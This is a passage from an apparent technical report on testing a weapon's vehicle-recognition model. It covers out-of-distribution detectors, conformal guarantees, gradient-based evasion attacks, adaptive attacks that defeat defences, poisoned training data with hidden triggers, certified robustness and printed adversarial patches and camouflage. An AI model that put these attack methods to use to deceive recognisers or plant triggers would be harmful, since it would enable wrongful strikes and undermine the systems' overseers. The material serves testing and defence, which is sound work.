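| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1 | 90.2 |

On the harder sets, none of the more elaborate scores in the table beat the baseline, but nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the four on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. No method was best on every set, so a programme that picks a detector from a public ranking cannot expect the ranking to hold for its own camera and vehicles.

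Zhang and colleagues then added familiar objects in changed conditions, such as blurred photographs and drawings, which the detectors were also supposed to accept. On the harder sets, most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC, and the baseline fell from 76.0 to 60.8 per cent. The detectors were reacting to blur and style as well as to new kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault, because a person would still call a blurred dog a dog. It is less clearly a fault in a weapon, because the classifier's own accuracy fell from 76 to 54 per cent when they added the altered pictures, which gave reason to doubt some of the labels the detectors flagged.

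Newer image models score higher on the older tests, but a harder test shows that they still miss many unfamiliar images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet's own test images, some of which are wrongly labelled, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Annotators checked 2,597 doubtful images using reverse image search and a language model, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 categories. The team combined eight classifiers with 21 detection scores. When set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the best combination also accepted 64.4 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. In the 10,000-frame example, that detector would catch 36 unfamiliar frames instead of 70, and about 7 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

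These images were bound to be difficult, because people had already confused them with a known category. One of the same classifiers accepted only 16.9 per cent of the unfamiliar images in NINCO, an earlier hand-checked set, and 1.2 per cent of those in a set of plants. A force should expect both easy and hard cases. A cow on the road would be an easy case, like the plants, and a tracked excavator would be a hard one, like the fish.

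Larger models do not always detect unfamiliar inputs better. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that detection improves on comparatively easy pairs of data sets as the image model DINOv3 gets larger. On the 655 difficult images, however, the largest DINOv3 accepted 64.4 per cent and a model with about one twentieth as many parameters accepted 65.0 per cent, a difference well within sampling error.

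Rozumnyi and colleagues had more success with models that compare pictures with words. They asked a language model to name 20 close relatives of each known category, and flagged an image if it matched those names better than the known ones. The best model then accepted about 51 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar. This fell to 6 per cent when the team supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. No real detector could have that list in advance. But if analysts can name the excavators, snowploughs and airport fire engines that the recogniser might confuse with armour, the software has a much better chance of catching them, though it gains little against vehicles that nobody thought to name.

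### Objects that never get a box

All the tests above concern classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture. The vehicle recogniser instead proposes many boxes and discards those with low scores. The out-of-distribution detector examines only the remaining boxes, so it cannot flag an unfamiliar vehicle if the recogniser has kept no box around it.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested several box-drawing models, including versions of the widely used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, on photographs of objects outside their training categories, grouped by similarity to the training data. When the objects were similar, such as a fox for a model trained on dogs, the models and the scores used to flag unknown objects together correctly identified about 14 per cent as unknown. For the most dissimilar objects, the figure was about 3 per cent with scores based on the model's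 outputs and about 9 per cent with scores based on its features, and most of the rest were not detected at all. The models detected similar objects more often, but also mistook them for known ones more often.

The usual measures had not shown the problem. In one set of pictures from an older benchmark, a model drew no boxes in 59 per cent of them, so researchers had been calculating AUROC from the other 41 per cent. Montoya and colleagues point out that lowering the box threshold would give the detector more to examine. It would also make the vehicle recogniser draw more boxes around rocks and sheds.

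Missing an object can be harmful even though the aircraft attacks only objects it has boxed. A new type of armoured vehicle would drive past undetected, and a crew that relied on the boxes might not notice a school bus parked beside the target.

### Radar pictures of military vehicles

Two teams have tested detectors on a task closer to a weapon's, using images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path. Lee and Kim trained a network on five of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images. These five included a self-propelled howitzer and several armoured personnel carriers. They treated the other five, which included two tanks, a lorry and a bulldozer, as unknown. Maximum softmax probability separated known from unknown types fairly well, but much worse when they swapped the two groups. A tester who tried only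 the first split would have missed this weakness.

Lee and Kim also chose each threshold by looking at all the test images, including those of unknown types, which a force in the field cannot do. They argue that the best threshold changes with the number and type of unknown vehicles, so one tuned on a few examples becomes less accurate as new unknown vehicles appear. They propose scoring the differences between pairs of feature lists instead of the features themselves, to cancel background clutter and keep the threshold stable.

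In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories asked whether unfamiliar images are the ones a recogniser gets wrong. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with heavy noise added. They then ran a nearest-neighbour detector, set to flag about 1 per cent of familiar images as unfamiliar, on four of the networks.

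| Test images | Share flagged (%) | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6 | High |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92 | High |
| Real radar, same viewing angles | 16–32 | Lower than on simulated images without noise |
| Real radar, much steeper angle | 82–96 | Lower |
| Ordinary photographs, or pure noise | 100 | Not applicable |

The detector flagged many more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the networks labelled the clean images more accurately. At the steep angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues conclude that detection cannot replace a measure of accuracy. A flagged image is unusual by the network's internal measure, but its label may still be right, and the label on an unflagged image may be wrong.

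In the steep-angle test, the radar had moved from about 15 degrees above the horizon to about 30, and the detector flagged more than four in five of the pictures. A similar detector might have warned the Air Force team in Simpson's case that its recogniser was receiving images unlike those it had learned from. But the test contained only 114 steep-angle images of two vehicle types, and the same detector also flagged up to a third of real images taken at the usual angles.

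### What theory rules out

More training pictures cannot prevent every failure of this kind. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending their 2022 conference paper) examines when an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. It calls the task learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable as the number of examples grows, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every situation under consideration. It proves that the task is not learnable if those situations can include ones where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

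For example, a distant armoured vehicle and a distant excavator may appear as the same dark smudge in the vehicle recogniser's images. The best rule is to accept the smudge in a region with no excavators and reject it in a region full of them. The training set contains only armoured vehicles and lorries, so it is the same for both regions, and any algorithm will learn the same rule for both. That rule must be wrong in one of them, however many pictures of armoured vehicles the developers add.

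Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible colour pictures of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, has more than two million digits. Learnability guarantees performance only as the number of examples grows without limit, so it gives little assurance for a collection of 50,000.

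Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. This fits the benchmarks, where detectors do best on inputs such as plants and pure noise. The researchers advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They studied a weaker standard, in which the number of examples needed may vary from case to case rather than having one limit for all cases. Under this standard, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. But a test team with a deadline may still not know which case it faces, and therefore how many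 pictures are enough.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

With conformal prediction, the software reports a set of labels instead of one. The method provides a mathematical guarantee that the set will contain the correct label at least, say, 95 per cent of the time, without any assumption about how the recogniser works.

Developers take 999 labelled pictures that they did not use for training. For each, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the correct label, so a larger value means a worse error. They call the 950th smallest value q. For a new picture, the software reports every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3, so a picture with probabilities of 0.6 for "armoured" and 0.4 for "lorry" gets both labels, and the result is inconclusive. A picture with 0.98 for "armoured" gets only that label.

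If the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the values are sorted from smallest to largest. The chance that it lands in the first 950 is therefore at least 950 in 1,000. In general, with n pictures and a permitted error rate α, developers take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest value, and the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α.

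The guarantee applies to the average over all pictures. If 90 per cent of the pictures show lorries and the rest show armoured vehicles, the sets could contain the correct label for 98 per cent of lorries and only 68 per cent of armoured vehicles and still reach 95 per cent overall. Developers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, if they have enough pictures of each.

The guarantee no longer holds when new pictures come from a different source than the calibration pictures. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new pictures together does not change their joint probability. Snow breaks this condition if the calibration pictures had none, and so does a new sensor or an enemy who changes how vehicles look. A new type of object breaks it completely, because the correct label is not on the list. The excavator from the earlier example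 would receive the single label "armoured", and nothing in the output would show that the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applied. Corrections exist for some changes, but they need information about how the new conditions differ from the old.

Developers can apply the same ranking to an unfamiliarity score. This limits the rate of false alarms for familiar pictures but does not guarantee what share of unfamiliar pictures the detector will catch. The threshold that Rainey and colleagues used, which works in much the same way, kept false alarms near the intended 1 per cent on images like those in training and flagged about half or more of the clean simulations.

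### From benchmark to aircraft

A crew might tolerate one false alarm an hour. At one frame a second, that means accepting 99.97 per cent of familiar frames. The usual benchmark setting of 95 per cent would produce 180 false alarms an hour. Published results at that setting therefore overstate how well the detector would perform for this crew, because a stricter limit on false alarms can only let more unfamiliar frames through. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove many isolated alarms, but it would not help a detector that misses the excavator, since successive frames of the same vehicle look alike and will often produce the same mistake.

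A programme would also need to test the detector on vehicles that resemble its targets. One way is to train the recogniser several times, leaving out a different vehicle type each time, and count how often the detector flags the missing type. Lee and Kim's reversed split shows why one such trial is not enough. Even a full set of trials would not test the version issued to the force, because that version will have learned from all the types.

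The detectors of 2025 and 2026 can catch a failed camera, a picture from the wrong kind of sensor and some large changes of viewpoint. They are much less dependable when an unfamiliar vehicle looks like a familiar one, which is the case most likely to end in a wrongful strike. A force can reasonably use a detector as an extra safeguard inside the declared operating envelope, with a tested fallback for when it gives a warning, but the absence of a warning does not justify flying outside the envelope.

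## How is a component tested against deliberate deception?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered or staged so that a component gets it wrong. Good results in ordinary conditions are poor evidence that a component can handle such inputs, so testers have to act as attackers. They write down what an attacker could want, know and change, and identify where the attacker could interfere. Then they choose attacks, measure how much the attacks degrade the component's performance, repair the component and attack the repaired version.

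### The attacker on paper

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. One attacker may want armoured vehicles to pass as lorries. Another may want the aircraft to strike a civilian lorry, either to waste the munition or to discredit the force that fired it. These aims need separate tests, because a recogniser may resist one kind of attack and not the other. Smith and colleagues put the threat model in the first of eight steps, before the testing team looks for weaknesses. They also want the team to include specialists in attacks on machine learning.

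It is harder to decide how much the attackers in a test should know about the model. In a white-box test, they have the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box test, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A force that loses aircraft over enemy territory should not rely on black-box tests alone, even if its recogniser is secret. It should assume that the enemy will have a copy, because software can be recovered from wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators have shown.

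Keeping a component's parameters secret gives limited protection, even if the enemy has not captured a copy. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a technique dating from 2016 to alter pictures so that they fooled a set of public image models. They then submitted the pictures to commercial systems whose parameters they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or accept a forbidden image, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 per cent across six models. Secrecy still hindered the attackers, whose attempts to pass one person off as another almost all failed when they made only very faint changes. An enemy without a copy of the vehicle recogniser would probably need larger alterations than one who had it.

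### Where an attacker can interfere

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data from it.

| Point of attack | Example for the vehicle recogniser | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Somebody plants altered or mislabelled pictures in a public collection | Trace where the pictures came from; search the trained model for hidden triggers |
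| Supply chain | A downloaded model or software library already contains the fault | The same search, plus ordinary software security tests |
| Sensor input | Somebody changes what the camera sees, or the picture it produces | Evasion attacks |
| Network and storage | An intruder replaces the model file or lowers the threshold | Try to break in and make the change |

Someone who attacks through the network may not need to know anything about machine learning. Smith and colleagues note that systems often keep their trained model and thresholds in files that an intruder could edit. If an intruder lowers the recogniser's threshold from 0.8 to 0.1, it will label many more lorries "armoured vehicle", even though the model's parameters have not changed since testing. The National Academies committee thought that the most likely attacks begin with this kind of access, and that conventional threats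 to software and networks often outweigh the new ones. It also warned that an attacker who can query a model many times might reconstruct some of its training data. For a weapon, that could reveal which vehicles a force has photographed.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the component alone and alters its input. During training, developers adjust the parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when the recogniser gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker adjusts the picture to increase it. For a picture x with correct label y, the worst case is

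max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the recogniser, L is the loss, and δ is the list of changes to the picture's numbers. The condition limits each change to at most ε. A common limit is 4/255, or four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, a change that a person would hardly notice.

Nobody can try every possible δ, so testers use a search. Projected gradient descent, the basis of many such tests, first calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each number in the picture changes. It moves every number a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a number has now strayed more than ε from its original value, the software moves it back to the limit. This is the "projection", written Π:

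xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

The software repeats these steps, often dozens of times, and may start again from several random points in case the first climb ended on a minor peak. (The method climbs, despite its name, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

A simplified recogniser shows why such small changes work. Suppose the gap between its "armoured" and "lorry" logits is a weighted sum of the 921,600 numbers in a 640 by 480 pixel picture, scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.0005 or −0.0005. A picture of an armoured vehicle produces a gap of 4. If random noise moves each number up or down by 4/255, the effects nearly cancel, and the gap typically shifts by less than 0.01. An attacker who chooses the direction for each number can make all the effects add up, which shifts the gap by 921,600 × 0.0005 × 4/255, or about 7.2, and changes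 the label to "civilian lorry". The attacker's change is no larger than the noise at any pixel, but its effect is 960 times as great. A recogniser that works with a noisy sensor may therefore have no resistance to an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that input changes can fool a real network even when they are calculated as if the network were a simple weighted sum. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, describes this result.

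The search may not find the worst picture for the component, so the accuracy that testers measure under attack is an upper limit on its accuracy against a perfect attacker.

### Choosing attacks and counting results

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a component still labels correctly under attack. Testers should count a picture only if the component labels it correctly under every attack they try. Suppose a component labels all 100 test pictures correctly when not under attack, and each of four attacks fools it on 10 of them. If the attacks all succeed on the same 10 pictures, robust accuracy is 90 per cent, but if no two succeed on the same picture, it is 60 per cent.

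RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. One of the four does not use gradients, so it can still work where gradients are misleading. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers used it to recheck more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

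*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites a warning by Carlini and colleagues that testers who use only one fixed size of permitted change, ε, can mistake a failed attack for real robustness. They can check for this by raising ε step by step. At ε = 1 the attacker may replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero, and if it levels off at 50 per cent, something is wrong with the attack.

Attackers can also alter images in other ways. MultiRobustBench applies nine, including stretching, recolouring and altered compression, at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that when the benchmark's developers scored 16 models by their worst result, the models did worse than random guessing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which changing hue and saturation, but not brightness, cut the accuracy of image classifiers to below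 10 per cent. A classifier that withstands faint pixel changes could therefore fail on a picture with an odd colour cast.

For a weapon, the test team would need to report robust accuracy separately for lorries and for armoured vehicles, since mistaking a lorry for an armoured vehicle harms different people than the reverse mistake. It would also need to trace the effect of each successful attack through the rest of the system. A false label on one frame may have no effect if the aircraft requires the same label on ten frames in a row, so in that case the team should attack all ten.

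### Repair and adaptive attacks

The usual repair is adversarial training. Developers attack the component throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. In symbols, they look for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε]

The inner part is the attacker's problem described above, so every training step includes an attack, and training takes several times as long. The repair also works mainly against the kind of change used in training. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note that its benefit does not carry over from one threat model to another.

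Developers have tried many defences that need less computation, such as filtering the picture before it reaches the recogniser or adding a detector for altered pictures. Many of these did well against existing attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

Suppose, for example, that a developer makes the software round every pixel value in the picture to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel value now usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent makes no progress. The recogniser therefore appears highly robust in the test, even though pictures that fool it still exist. An adaptive attacker calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding, uses it to choose the changes, and checks the result on the real system with rounding.

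In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference relied on unusable gradients of this sort, and adaptive attacks fully or partly defeated all seven. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, who describe both studies, add that Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten methods for detecting altered pictures. The out-of-distribution detectors described earlier may be vulnerable in the same way, because an enemy who knows about the detector can look for a picture that fools both it and the recogniser.

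The pattern has continued with diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues showed that earlier tests of this defence had calculated the gradients wrongly and had tried too few of its random draws. When both faults were corrected, the defence failed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Google's Gemini team, makes a similar point about tests on language models, where attacks that take no account of the defence often miss what a resourceful adversary would do.

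Testing with adaptive attacks is expensive because specialists must study each defence and design an attack for it. RobustBench's maintainers say that such attacks "cannot be standardized by definition", so they publish results from a fixed set of attacks and welcome stronger ones from outsiders. Outsiders will not have a weapons programme's recogniser, so the programme would have to pay a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and give it the design of the defence. The National Academies committee wanted red teams to work closely with testers, so that each weakness the red teams find becomes a routine test. After a repair, testers also have to repeat the ordinary tests, because the repair may have made the recogniser worse on unaltered pictures.

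### Robust accuracy beside ordinary accuracy

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model in each of four rankings. CIFAR-100 contains tiny pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 categories.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Robust accuracy (%) | Same model, ordinary accuracy (%) | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy (%) |
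|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 75.28 | 93.60 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total length | 87.28 | 95.51 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per number | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

(The total length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.) On ImageNet, changes that a person would hardly notice made the best defended model mislabel about one in five of the pictures it had labelled correctly. The model still did much better than undefended networks, which usually score close to zero under such attacks.

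The defence also reduces ordinary accuracy, though part of the gap in the table arises because the undefended models have better designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, the defended ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate. This loss has shrunk as defended ImageNet models have improved, from an average of 62.6 per cent ordinary accuracy in 2019 to 77.4 per cent in 2024. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so an unpublished system might perform better than these figures.

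A force would lose that accuracy on every flight and benefit only when somebody attacks. Suppose an undefended recogniser is right on 90 per cent of ordinary pictures and none of the altered ones, while a defended version is right on 80 per cent of ordinary pictures and 60 per cent of altered ones. The defended version makes fewer errors overall only if the enemy has altered more than one picture in seven. The defence may still be worthwhile below that share, because the enemy will choose to alter the pictures where an error does most damage. A programme therefore has to weigh the harm from each error as well as the number of errors.

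### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Evasion tests cover attacks on a finished component. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data earlier, before the component is finished. Crude poisoning makes the recogniser worse in general, which an ordinary test on clean, locked pictures can show. A hidden trigger is harder to find. To plant one, the attacker adds training pictures that contain a particular mark and gives them the label the attacker wants. The finished recogniser behaves normally until the mark appears, so it can pass every test in the previous sections.

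Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A ten-by-ten-pixel square in only two colours has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns, and a trigger could also be a shape or a colour filter over the whole picture. The National Academies committee called such exhaustive testing "intractable".

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI to find triggers in finished models without the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. In weight analysis, testers look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, usually by comparing them with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. This is quick but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion is slower and was arguably more successful. Software searches for a change that produces the attacker's output,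 much as in an evasion attack, but the same change has to work on many different pictures. If one small pattern turns nearly every lorry into an "armoured vehicle", the testers have reason to suspect a trigger.

Detectors may still be wrong. Models can pick up shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, and these "natural Trojans" look so much like planted ones that they cause false alarms. Such alarms are still useful for safety, because an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it too. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors tended to overfit to the models they were developed on. They were sensitive to details such as how fast and how long a model was trained, and a method that worked on images often failed on text.

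In one experiment, triggers that changed the texture of a whole picture were much harder to identify than patches. Organisers of a 2024 competition planted 16 triggers in one image classifier. A TrojAI team used a tool called FEUD to reconstruct them as pictures, and 100 people then tried to recognise each trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish patch 92 per cent of the time and a fork 85 per cent. They recognised two texture triggers, elephant skin and wood grain, 5 per cent of the time, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. FEUD was designed for patches, but most other entries also did badly on textures. A test programme that searched only for patches could therefore miss a recogniser poisoned to respond to a certain tint.

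Finding a trigger does not make the component safe. Reese and colleagues consider removing a trigger completely without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem, so a weapons programme may have to retrain the component on data it can vouch for. Testers can check their own procedures by planting a known trigger in a copy of the recogniser and seeing whether their search, or the monitor intended for the fielded system, detects it.

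### Certified robustness

Attacks can only show that a component is vulnerable. Certification is meant to prove that no change below a certain size will alter a given label, whatever the attack. One widely studied method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the recogniser on all of them and reports the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

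Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The reported label then cannot change as long as the total length of the attacker's change is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

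The reason is easiest to see with two labels. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and the recogniser labels 90 per cent of them "armoured". Altering the picture moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. The boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the majority label changes only once the cloud has moved 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

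The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including adaptive ones. But it guarantees only that the smoothed recogniser's label will stay the same, so a wrong label, such as "armoured" for a lorry, can also be certified. Testers also have to estimate pA from a limited number of copies. With 1,000 copies, even a unanimous vote shows only that pA is above about 0.993, at 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. Running the recogniser 1,000 times for each frame would be a heavy load for a drone's computer.

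A radius of 0.64 is also very small for a normal picture. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over its 921,600 numbers, each can change by 0.64/960, which is about one sixth of a brightness step. On a CIFAR picture, which has only 3,072 numbers, the same radius allows about three steps per number.

If a camouflage net thrown over an armoured vehicle changes 15,000 of the picture's numbers by 0.2 each, the length of that change is 0.2 × √15,000, or about 24.5. This is 38 times the certified radius, so the certificate is still true but does not cover the net. Adding more noise would not help much, because certifying a change of 24.5 with the same probabilities would require σ of about 19. Noise 19 times as strong as the picture's full brightness range would make the picture unrecognisable. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of such a disguise, since moving the camera slightly can change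 as many numbers as the net does without hiding the vehicle.

### What a pass supports

If the recogniser passes, the testers might defensibly report that four specialists, with a full copy of the recogniser and its defences, spent six weeks altering 1,000 digital pictures, changing each number in a picture by up to 4/255, and that the recogniser still labelled 930 of them correctly. This result supports the claim that the recogniser resists the attacks those specialists tried, within that threat model. It doesn't cover larger changes or poisoned training data, and the next section deals with paint, patches and decoys in front of a real camera.

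In operational use, the recogniser would have to resist whatever the enemy does. The Department of Defense acknowledges that a test team's assumptions about adversaries may not fully represent real threats. It recommends repeating adversarial tests as knowledge of the system grows, and having red teams attack it after fielding. An enemy who had recovered a crashed aircraft would not be limited to six weeks, and would need to find only one reliable deception. That deception would probably work on every other aircraft carrying the same version of the recogniser.

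## Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

The attacks in the previous section changed pixel values in an image file. An enemy who wants to hide an armoured vehicle from the recogniser usually cannot reach that file, and has to alter the vehicle or the ground around it instead. The attack may lose some of its effect when the aircraft's camera photographs the scene, and published experiments differ widely on how much.

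### From picture file to road

Many physical attacks use a patch, a pattern that the attacker designs on a computer, prints, and lays on or near the object. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a patch of 1.2 by 0.8 metres fills 96 pixels. From twice as far away, it fills only 24 and loses its fine detail. An aircraft flying at 40 metres a second moves 40 centimetres during a hundredth-of-a-second exposure, which blurs the pattern by four 10-centimetre pixels. From a low angle, a patch on a roof looks like a narrow strip. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and sunlight and shade change the printed colours further.

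Attackers prepare for these changes with a method called expectation over transformation. While adjusting the patch, the software pastes it into many pictures at random sizes, angles and brightnesses, and keeps the adjustments that work best on average. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that this improves the patch but doesn't show how well it will work once in place, because that depends on the camera's path and the target's pose.

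When an aircraft uses video, the effect of a patch depends on how the aircraft combines frames. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle in 80 per cent of frames, independently. Over ten frames, the recogniser still has an 89 per cent chance of detecting the vehicle at least once. But if the aircraft attacks only after ten detections in a row, the chance of getting them in any given ten frames is about one in ten million. Successive frames look alike, so the real probabilities are less extreme.

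The enemy also gets little feedback. In a laboratory, software can submit thousands of pictures and read the score for each one. On a battlefield, the enemy sees only whether the aircraft attacked and, if it didn't, may not know why.

### Patches seen from above

Early work on hiding military equipment from drones was entirely digital. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried to stop YOLOv2, a widely used detector, from finding parked aeroplanes in satellite pictures. They measured its average precision, which combines the share of aeroplanes found with the share of detections that are correct, and set its score on unaltered pictures at 100 per cent. A patch designed to fool the detector, one fifth as wide and high as the box around the aeroplane, cut the score to 5.6 per cent. A patch of random colours the same size cut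 it to 52.3 per cent just by covering part of the aeroplane. When both patches were half as wide and high, the designed one still cut the score to 37.8 per cent, while the random one left it at 94.0 per cent. The team expected a printed patch to work about as well but had not tested one.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, did print their patches. With full knowledge of a car detector based on YOLOv3, they looked for the pattern that minimised

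highest detection score in the picture + 0.01 × NPS + 2.5 × TV

NPS, the non-printability score, rises as colours move further from those a printer can produce. TV, total variation, rises with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The researchers put the patches on the roofs of three real cars or laid them in strips on the ground around the cars, then filmed from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The table gives the average fall in the detector's score.

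| Scene and position | Random pattern, digital (%) | Designed patch, digital (%) | Designed patch, outdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29 | 71 | 66 to 80 |
| Side street, ground strips | 22 | 81 | 25 and 57 |
| Car park, roof | 51 | 88 | 25, 49 and 79 |

On the side street, the roof patches worked as well as they had in digital tests. The ground strips, which had done better in those tests, did worse. In the car park, detection scores for two of the three cars fell no more than a random pattern had lowered them digitally. Du and colleagues filmed only designed patches, so part of the outdoor effect may have come simply from having a large sheet of paper on the roof. A lower score also does not always hide a car, because one that normally scores 0.9 and loses 25 per cent still scores about 0.67, above the team's detection threshold of 0.5.

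Du and colleagues filmed almost 5,800 frames with patches, but the frames show only three cars, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reprints their measurements in its table of outdoor results, so it does not add a second field trial. In its new digital tests, the ground strips again ranked first. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on exact placement around the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

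### A full-size car

Researchers who design camouflage for a whole vehicle have often tested it on model cars. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) describes 4,032 photographs of seven 1:12 models, taken from 5 and 10 centimetres away, equivalent to 0.6 and 1.2 metres at full scale. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models for its "real-world" tests.

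Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a real Peugeot 307 in printed film and took 394 photographs of it with and without the wrap, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The table shows the share of plain cars, and then of camouflaged cars, that three detectors missed.

| Detector | Simulation (%) | Scale model (%) | Real car (%) |
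|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 → 59.5 | 31.6 → 19.8 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2 → 63.2 | 39.7 → 47.3 | 4.7 → 10.5 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 → 63.3 | 32.8 → 62.8 | 0.0 → 2.5 |

The camouflage raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 50 percentage points in simulation and by 2.5 points on the real car. Two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed slightly fewer cars with the camouflage than without it.

These results do not prove that camouflage of this kind is harmless. Di and colleagues had designed the pattern against YOLOv3 and for a different car, so they had to stretch and enlarge it to fit the Peugeot, and the wheels and windows stayed bare. They photographed the car with and without camouflage about a week apart, and the detectors found the simulated pictures harder even without camouflage. An enemy who had a copy of the right recogniser and fitted the pattern to the right vehicle might do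 better.

The view from above may also favour the attacker, because it shows mostly roof and hides the wheels. Di and colleagues took 26 pictures from a drone, in which detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. They give examples but no miss rate, so this test is the least informative, although it comes closest to the aircraft's view.

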